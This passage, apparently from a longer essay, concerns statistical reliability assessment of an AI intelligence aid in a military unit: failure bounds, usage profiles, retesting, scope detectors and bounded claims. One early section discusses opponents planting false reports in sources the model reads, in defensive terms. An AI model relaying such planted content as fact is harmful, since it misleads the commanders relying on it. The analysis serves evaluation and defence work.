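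The always-succeeds column is an upper bound only if e is right, and there are several reasons to doubt that anyone can know e. One is that people tend to estimate the share of documents an opponent controls, while the formula needs the share of demands. Suppose 1% of the reports in the cell's store are false and spread at random. A question that draws on five reports will include at least one false report 5% of the time, and a summary of forty reports will include one 33% of the time. Most false reports would not spoil a whole summary, so the 34.8% in the table is a worst case, but 1% would have been far too low a value for e. A false report can also stay in a conversation and affect later answers, and e should then include those demands too.

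Past records are also a weak guide. The cell could examine 300 old demands, find no sign of an opponent, and calculate that e is below 1%. That figure includes only recognised deception, and it is valid only if the opponent behaves as it did before. An opponent has good reason to wait. If it does nothing all year and then controls all thirty demands on the night of an attack, its share of the year's 10,400 demands is 0.3%. The failure probability rises only from 2.7% to 3.0% for the year, but it is 100% on that night.

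An assessor can set an upper limit on e by identifying which channels an opponent could reach. Captured documents, public web pages and reports from partner forces are easier to influence than the standing instructions or the officer's question. If 30% of demands include something from a reachable channel, e is at most 30% and the bound is 31.9%. That is too high to justify accepting the aid, but engineers can use the list of reachable channels to decide where to add protection, for example by marking the source of each passage or having a person check answers that draw on them.

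The ceiling is also incomplete, because an opponent can influence honest reports. A patrol that mistakes a decoy for a tank will report a tank in good faith, and the aid will summarise the report correctly. Whether this counts as a failure of the aid depends on the assessor's definition, but the commander is misled either way. If decoys count as enemy influence, almost every report about the enemy comes through a channel it can reach.

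An opponent can also change the conditions of use without altering any text. Early in the war, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. If the cell's aid switches to locally stored documents when it loses its network link, an attack that cuts the link changes what the model reads.

Counting demand types is unlikely to reveal a careful opponent, who will make its inputs resemble ordinary ones. Comparing sources is more promising, because the cell can investigate within hours if one sensor or partner unit repeatedly contradicts the others. Other deceptions are discovered only when a patrol visits the place days later, and some never are. Even one confirmed false input should prompt the cell to review every answer that drew on the same source, as well as the assumed value of e. The cell should also review e whenever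 it connects a new source or has reason to think the opponent has obtained a copy of the aid.

More random testing does not solve this problem. Zhao recommends a separate security claim supported by adversarial tests and by worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning, which treats the opponent as a player who responds to the defence. The cell would then report 2.7% as the failure probability without an opponent, and separately describe what it has done about opponents.

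### Deciding when to test again

If a cell checks its numbers every week and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Lowering the chance per check to 0.1% brings the yearly figure down to 5%, but the monitor then needs a larger change or more weeks of data to detect a problem. Zhao notes that continuous monitoring needs rules that account for repeated decisions. A cell can use a sensitive alarm that leads only to a closer look, such as auditing 50 more answers, and a stricter one that leads to a full retest.

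The judge that scores the aid's answers can also change. Suppose the judge is a language model, and an update raises the share of failures it catches from 70% to 90%. The recorded failure rate rises from 1.9% to 2.4%, though the aid still fails on 2.7% of demands. Someone who saw only the recorded rates would think the aid had become worse. Zhao therefore recommends separate version numbers for the service, the profile and the judge. The cell can also keep a set of expert-marked answers and test every new judge on it before trusting its scores.

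Zhao would attach a review date to every reliability claim, along with a list of changes that would prompt an earlier review. tairc's warning signs include a sustained rise in questions the system cannot answer, citations that do not match their sources, requests outside the system's scope, and manual corrections. The number of corrections depends on how often people check, so an audit should accompany the count. Some changes do not cross any threshold, so if nothing has triggered a review in six months, the cell should still draw a new sample of demands and compare it with the profile.

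The plan should also state in advance what happens once a trigger is met, because a unit in combat will not switch off an aid for two weeks while experts check 300 answers. The cell might keep using the aid for routine summaries but have officers read the original reports whenever the aid has reconciled conflicting ones. If the new problem comes from a model update, the cell might return to the previous version, provided the supplier still offers it.

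Someone must also have the authority to enforce the plan. In its January strategy, the Department of War listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to faster fielding, and gave a Barrier Removal Board the power to waive requirements that do not come from statute. The board could therefore waive a retest rule that exists only in a programme's own test plan. Kane and Chaudhry write that the June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to carry it out and directed no money to it.

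## What can be claimed when the profile is unknown

A unit that deploys before anyone has retested its aid has old test results for each type of demand, but does not know how often each type will now arise. An assessor can still make several kinds of claim, which differ in how much they depend on what officers will ask.

### A failure rate for each demand type

The simplest claim gives a failure rate for each type of demand but no overall rate. For example, the cell's testers might have run 300 demands of each type on the configuration in use.

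| Demand type | Failures in 300 tests | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine summaries | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| Archive questions | 12 | 4% | 6.4% |
| Reconciling conflicting reports | 60 | 20% | 24% |

None of these figures depends on the shares of the three types, and a commander can act on them directly. For example, the commander might let the aid write summaries unsupervised, have officers check its archive answers, and have people do the reconciliations themselves.

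If the aid's failure rate stays within a limit on every type of input, its overall failure rate does too, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. Littlewood and Strigini, in their guidelines for the European Space Agency, apply this rule to programs that run one part at a time, but warn that it can set needlessly strict targets for parts that seldom run. The cell's engineers would have to cut the reconciliation failure rate from 20% to 2% to meet a 2% limit on every type. They could meet 2% overall in garrison by halving the archive failure rate and cutting the reconciliation rate to 15%.

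The main weakness of separate bounds for each question type is that the mix of questions within a type can change. The failure rate for archive questions rose from 4% to 12% when the unit moved to ground with few records, although the questions still belonged to the same type. The chance that at least one bound is too low also grows with the number of bounds. It can reach 14% with three separate 95% bounds and 64% with twenty. A commander deciding whether to field the aid will also want an overall failure rate, which requires assuming a profile.

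### A range over plausible profiles

When an assessor cannot defend precise frequencies, Zhao suggests using sets or intervals of plausible profiles. For the cell, every mix between the garrison and combat proportions gives a failure probability per demand between 2.7% and 9.5%. The range stays the same if each share varies separately between its garrison and combat values, because the combat mix is still the worst combination.

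Such a range can be enough to settle a decision without being narrowed. On these estimates, every mix in the range meets a commander's limit of 10%, and none meets a limit of 2%. Whether the aid meets a 5% limit depends on the mix. If the mix shifts linearly from garrison to combat proportions, the failure rate reaches 5% when reconciliations make up about 17% of demands. The assessor can then claim a failure rate below 5% as long as reconciliations stay below about 17% of demands, and the cell can monitor that share.

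With no limits on the mix, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, because a unit might send only reconciliations. If reconciliations never exceed 40% of demands, the worst case is 40% reconciliations and 60% archive questions, which gives 10.4%, close to the 9.5% for the full combat profile. An assessor with little time should therefore look for an upper limit on the share of the worst type of demand.

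An untested type can add its whole share to the total, as the photographs of captured documents did in the earlier example. If these photographs make up at most 2% of combat demands, the upper end of the range rises from 9.5% to 11.3%. If nobody can put an upper limit on their share, the upper end is 100%.

These ranges use the estimated failure rates. Substituting the upper bounds from the table gives 4.6% for garrison and 12.4% for combat. Those figures are somewhat too cautious, since chance is unlikely to have made the estimates too low for all three types at once.

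The ends of the range also depend on the assessor's judgement. Littlewood and Strigini noted that predictions of how people will use a new information system often prove wrong, because users exploit its functions in unforeseen ways. A range of 2.7% to 9.5% covers the mixes that the assessor thought of, with no stated probability that it contains the true rate.

#### When the tests found no failures

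If testing produced no grave errors, the assessor has only the number of clean tests of each input type. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what can be claimed from such tests when the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix in testing. They were writing about computers that shut down nuclear reactors. Engineers had tested one, at the Sizewell B power station in England, on 5,000 simulated demands.

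At 95% confidence, a test with no failures leaves plausible any set of failure rates that would have produced about three failures on average. The worst case loads all of those onto the type with the fewest tests in proportion to its share of use. The bound is then approximately

upper bound = 3 × the largest value of (share of use / number of tests) among the types

Suppose the cell's testers run 1,000 demands and find no grave error, such as leaving out a damaged bridge. The table compares two ways of dividing those tests.

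| Division of 1,000 clean tests | Bound in garrison | Bound in combat | Bound for any mix of the three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrison proportions (700, 250 and 50) | 0.3% | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| Equal numbers of each type | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The equal split supports a weaker claim in garrison and a much stronger one everywhere else. An assessor who does not know the profile should probably choose it, or add tests wherever the share of use might rise.

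Bishop and Povyakalo show that extra tests can limit how much an error in the profile raises the bound on the probability of failure. In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests across five types of demand give a bound of 0.1%. The rarest type makes up 0.2% of use and gets only six tests. If its share of use rises by ten percentage points, the bound rises about fortyfold, to 4%. With 300 more tests of that type, a ten-point error in any one share raises the bound by at most 2.3 times. With 300 more tests of every type, the bound stays at 0.1% despite such an error.

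The method can also work from a single limit on how often any one input type occurs. To support a 1% bound on the failure rate for any mix of types, testers need about 300 tests of each type with no failures. If they know that no type will exceed 40% of use, 120 of each are enough.

The method relies on a complete list of types. Reactor engineers can draw one up because they have worked out which incidents should trigger a shutdown. The cell's officers enter free text, so the assessor can never be sure the list is complete. The 0.9% in the table covers only the three types the testers tried.

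### Comparing two models

Choosing between two models can require less knowledge of how they will be used than estimating the failure rate of either. If a new model fails less often than the old one on every demand type, it fails less often under any mix of those types, because both models face the same mix. For example, if the old model fails on 1% of summaries, 4% of archive questions and 20% of reconciliations, and the new model fails on 0.5%, 2% and 15%, the new model has a lower overall failure rate under any mix of the three, whether in garrison or in combat.

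The hypothetical upgrade in the last section did not have that advantage, because it halved failures on the two easier types but raised them from 20% to 30% on reconciliations. An assessor can still calculate the mix at which the two models have the same overall failure rate. With the other two types in garrison proportions, the new model is better while reconciliations make up less than about 8% of demands. With equal numbers of summaries and archive questions, as in combat, that threshold rises to about 11%. The cell's garrison share of 5% is below both thresholds and its combat share of 40% is far above them, so an assessor could identify the better model from even a poor estimate of the share.

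The argument fails if the mix of questions within a type changes. Suppose the old model fails on 2% of archive questions about well-documented places and 22% of those about poorly documented ones, while the new model fails on 1% and 25%. In garrison, where nine in ten archive questions concern well-documented places, the new model fails less often on the type overall, at 3.4% against 4%. In combat, where the split is even, it fails more often, at 13% against 12%. An assessor who saw only the garrison rate for each type would conclude that the new model was better everywhere.

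Testers also need enough evidence on every type, and the types on which both models do well need the most testing. Testers need roughly 3,700 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate. They need about 700 reconciliations from each to show that it has cut a 20% rate to 15%. It may be enough to make a weaker claim, which takes less testing. If the new model is at most one percentage point worse on every type, it is at most one point worse under any mix of types.

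Repeated runs on the same inputs can make a comparison look stronger than it is. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, GPT-5-mini did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on both types of substance, but all seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance. A different selection of substances could have reversed the order, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5-mini is at least as good under any mix of the two types.

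### Accepting only tested kinds of input

Engineers can also restrict the aid to the kinds of input that testers have tried and have it hand the rest back to a person. If the cell's aid refuses reconciliations, it fails on 1.8% of the demands it accepts in garrison and 2.5% in combat. No mix of the two remaining types can raise the failure rate above 4%. But people then do 5% of the work in garrison and 40% in combat.

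Work handed back to officers has its own failure rate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* treats a human reviewer as another system component with its own failure probability, but does not measure it. If officers in combat get 10% of reconciliations wrong, the failure probability across all the cell's demands falls from 9.5% to 5.5%. If tired officers get 25% wrong, it rises to 11.5% instead, and the cell would have done better to leave the work with the aid.

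Everything then depends on how well the software recognises inputs it should refuse. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this for services such as a shop's assistant that should answer questions about orders but not medicine. Before the model writes anything, the detector applies a simple classifier to the model's activations for the request at one layer. The classifier is trained on examples of supported and unsupported requests. The main comparison used Llama 2 7B, an old model.

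The detector easily caught unsupported requests on distant subjects, and it perfectly separated supported film-review sentences from unsupported translation material. Detection was harder on a collection of 77 kinds of request to a bank, of which the service supported 38. When set to catch 95% of the unsupported requests, the detector also rejected 18% of the valid ones. Every other detector in the comparison rejected more than 80%.

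Similar rates would make a restricted aid tiresome to use. Of 200 garrison demands in a week, 190 are summaries and archive questions and 10 are reconciliations. A detector that caught 95% of the reconciliations and wrongly refused 18% of the other demands would refuse about 44 in total, 34 of them wrongly. If it wrongly refused more than 80% of the other demands, that number would rise from 34 to more than 150. The cell's case may be harder than the bank's, because reconciliations often look like routine summaries.

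Li and colleagues guarantee a limit on the share of valid requests that the detector rejects, but they don't guarantee what share of unsupported requests it will catch. They set the threshold using a sample of requests that the service should accept, so that the detector rejects at most a chosen share of valid requests, plus a small allowance for the sample size. With 200 requests in the sample and a chosen share of 5%, the limit is about 5.5%. This limit holds only if later valid requests resemble the sample, so it depends on a profile too. If officers began to write in shorthand, the detector might refuse far more of their ordinary questions.

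A more basic difficulty, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), is that language models learn from such broad collections of text that the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has become blurry. In any case, the cell needs to separate tested inputs from untested ones. Its model has probably seen plenty of writing about bridges and vehicle weights and may answer a question about them fluently, although nobody has tested the aid on such questions.

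Rules based on visible features are cruder but easier to check. The aid could refuse any demand that includes an image, a report from a partner force, or more than ten reports. Testers can verify that the software applies such a rule, and the claim then covers every input the rule accepts. The rule would still accept two contradictory typed reports from the same unit, and an opponent can choose inputs that satisfy it.

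### Covering conditions without frequencies

A team with no information about use can list the conditions that might matter and include each one in the test. Designed experiments do this systematically, and O'Brien lists many conditions for systems like the cell's aid. The six factors produce 1,152 combinations, but about twenty well-chosen tests can cover every pair of levels from different factors, such as a novice user with a badly scanned document. An expert could judge those tests in a day.

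A claim of this kind records what the testers tried. It also rules out gross weaknesses, to an extent that depends on how many times they tested each condition. A single test would probably expose a condition in which the aid always fails, but would have only an even chance of exposing one in which it fails half the time. Five tests of a condition without a failure support a failure rate below 45%, ten support a rate below 26%, and thirty support a rate below about 10%.

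Littlewood and Strigini concluded that coverage criteria are not a practical way to demonstrate reliability. They acknowledged that coverage makes testers look at parts of a program that random tests would rarely reach. Testers may add such cases to a representative test, but must leave them out when they estimate the failure rate. To be cautious, they may still count the added cases that fail, since this can only raise the estimate.

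Bishop and Povyakalo show that coverage can make a small but definite contribution to a numerical claim. If a profile has 50 very rare types of demand, running at least five tests of each adds at most 250 to the 4,600 failure-free tests that support a failure probability below 0.1% at 99% confidence. The claim then still holds if any of those types turns out to make up as much as about 0.1% of use, though larger errors in the profile would require more tests.

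The list of test conditions may leave out one that matters. The Patriot's testers, for example, could have covered every combination of target speed and direction without testing a system that had been running for 100 hours.

### Frequency against severity

Engineers have long disputed whether testers should choose inputs in proportion to how often they occur in use. Frankl and colleagues defend the practice for acceptance testing, arguing that only tests drawn this way estimate the failure rate directly.

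Testing with representative inputs had critics, particularly when it replaced other testing. Cleanroom, a development method from the 1980s, relied on careful design and independent testing with such inputs, and generally left out the developers' own search for bugs. The testing author Boris Beizer said Cleanroom led to false confidence. Frankl and colleagues reported that experienced developers of software such as flight controls were "profoundly disturbed" by the suggestion that they give up fault-finding tests.

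Some evidence supports choosing tests by how often inputs occur in use. Littlewood and Strigini cite the timing fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. It had more than a 1% chance of appearing on any mission, so about 300 realistic trials would have had a 95% chance of exposing it. They also describe a comparison at a NASA centre in which Cleanroom and a hybrid method roughly halved testing effort, with similar or lower defect density. But NASA compared only two projects for each method, and defect counts do not show whether the remaining defects are serious.

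The critics' best argument is about rare demands with serious consequences. Littlewood and Strigini accept that code for recovering from hardware failures or corrupted data often fails, and that representative tests rarely run it. A type of demand that makes up one in 1,000 will be missing from about three in four random tests of 300 demands.

*AI Reliability Gap* (Vadlapati, 2026), an independent researcher's review of language models in medicine and defence, makes a similar point about average scores. A model that is right 90% of the time may make its errors anywhere, including on the most critical questions. The review also claims that failures are disproportionately concentrated where reliability matters most. The studies it cites, on confident errors and sensitivity to wording, show that the danger is real but do not measure how failures divide between critical and routine work.

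Both concerns fit into one formula. If c is the cost of a failure on a demand type, then

expected harm per demand = p₁f₁c₁ + p₂f₂c₂ + … + pₙfₙcₙ

This is the weighted sum for the failure probability, with each term multiplied by a loss. Suppose the cell's demands in garrison include a few questions about whether a bridge will carry a heavy vehicle. The losses in this table are invented, and a bad summary counts as 1.

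| Demand type | Share of use | Failure probability | Cost of a failure | Failures per 1,000 demands | Harm per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine summaries | 69.9% | 1% | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Archive questions | 25% | 4% | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Reconciliations | 5% | 20% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Bridge loads | 0.1% | 5% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **27** | **177** |

The bridge questions cause about one failure in 540 but 28% of the harm, so the critics are right that a failure rate can hide what matters most. But if bridge questions make up 1% of demands instead of 0.1%, the failure probability rises only from 2.70% to 2.74%, while the harm rises to about 627, or 3.5 times as much. Weighting failures by harm therefore makes the estimate more sensitive to the shares of rare demand types whose failures do grave harm, and a log usually has the least information about those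 shares.

The costs are also a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Strigini point out that losses such as lives and money may have no common unit, in which case a customer can set separate requirements for each.

Frankl and colleagues say in a footnote that their analysis ignores the consequences of failures, but that testers could apply it to each class of severity separately. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* notes that where every failure is catastrophic, assessments of safety and reliability need the same statistical reasoning. An assessor who does not know the share of each question type can apply this to the bridge questions by testing them as a separate type, with a strict limit on the failure rate that reflects the harm a wrong answer could do. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support a failure rate below 0.1%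 on those questions, however often officers ask them.

Fault-finding tests are also useful. Frankl and colleagues argue that when failures are already extremely rare in use, only a deliberate search offers some hope of finding and removing more of them.

### Zhao's bounded claim

Zhao deals with uncertainty about use by writing the conditions into the claim. He again uses the example of the customer-service assistant that handles billing disputes. The table lists the parts of his claim beside a version for the intelligence cell.

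| Part of the claim | Zhao's billing assistant | The cell's aid |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers described by a stated profile | Duty officers of one brigade, in garrison |
| Unit | One conversation about a billing dispute | One question with its follow-ups, until the officer changes the subject or the shift ends |
| Severity | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private data, or a false report that the dispute is resolved | An omission or error that could change the commander's decision |
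| Configuration | One version of the service | One version of the model, instructions, document store, tools, filters and settings |
| Validity period | A set period, ending early after specified changes | Six months, ending early if the unit deploys or a supplier changes the model |

The claim also needs a limit and a level of confidence. Zhao's company will accept the assistant only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. In his example the estimate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the assistant on this evidence, although the true probability may still be below 2.5%.

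Zhao's numbers are hypothetical and he does not give a number of tests, but 12 failures in about 670 independent tests would produce them. If the same failure rate appeared in roughly 1,400 tests, the upper bound would fall to the limit. The company would have to plan the larger test in advance.

Suppose the limit for the cell is 5% for failures of any severity. The garrison estimate of 2.7%, with a cautious upper bound of 4.6%, supports the claim that the aid meets it. The combat estimate of 9.5% is so far above the limit that the assessor can say the aid does not meet it. If the limit were 10%, the combat estimate would be just below it but the cautious bound of 12.4% would be above it, so the verdict should be "unsupported".

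Small user groups, privacy rules, selective feedback and judges who share the same bias can leave several very different estimates consistent with the data. Zhao says that the assessor should then report a conservative bound or call the claim unsupported, rather than give a single figure. An army may find an "unsupported" verdict hard to accept, because a commander can mistake it for "unsafe" and a supplier can present it as "no problems found". The assessor can reduce the confusion by naming the missing evidence, such as a log of combat demands or any test on photographs.

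The template still requires a profile, because its first line refers to one. The assessor must name the users and state which ones the evidence leaves out. Zhao describes the template as a research agenda that nobody has validated as a whole, and asks whether independent assessors working from the same specification would draw the same boundaries. A cell could test this with little effort by giving two assessors the same fifty conversations and asking each to mark where every demand ends and which answers could have changed the commander's decision. If they disagree on ten of the fifty, the failure rates they report could differ by up to twenty percentage points, and neither result could support a claim of a 1% failure rate.
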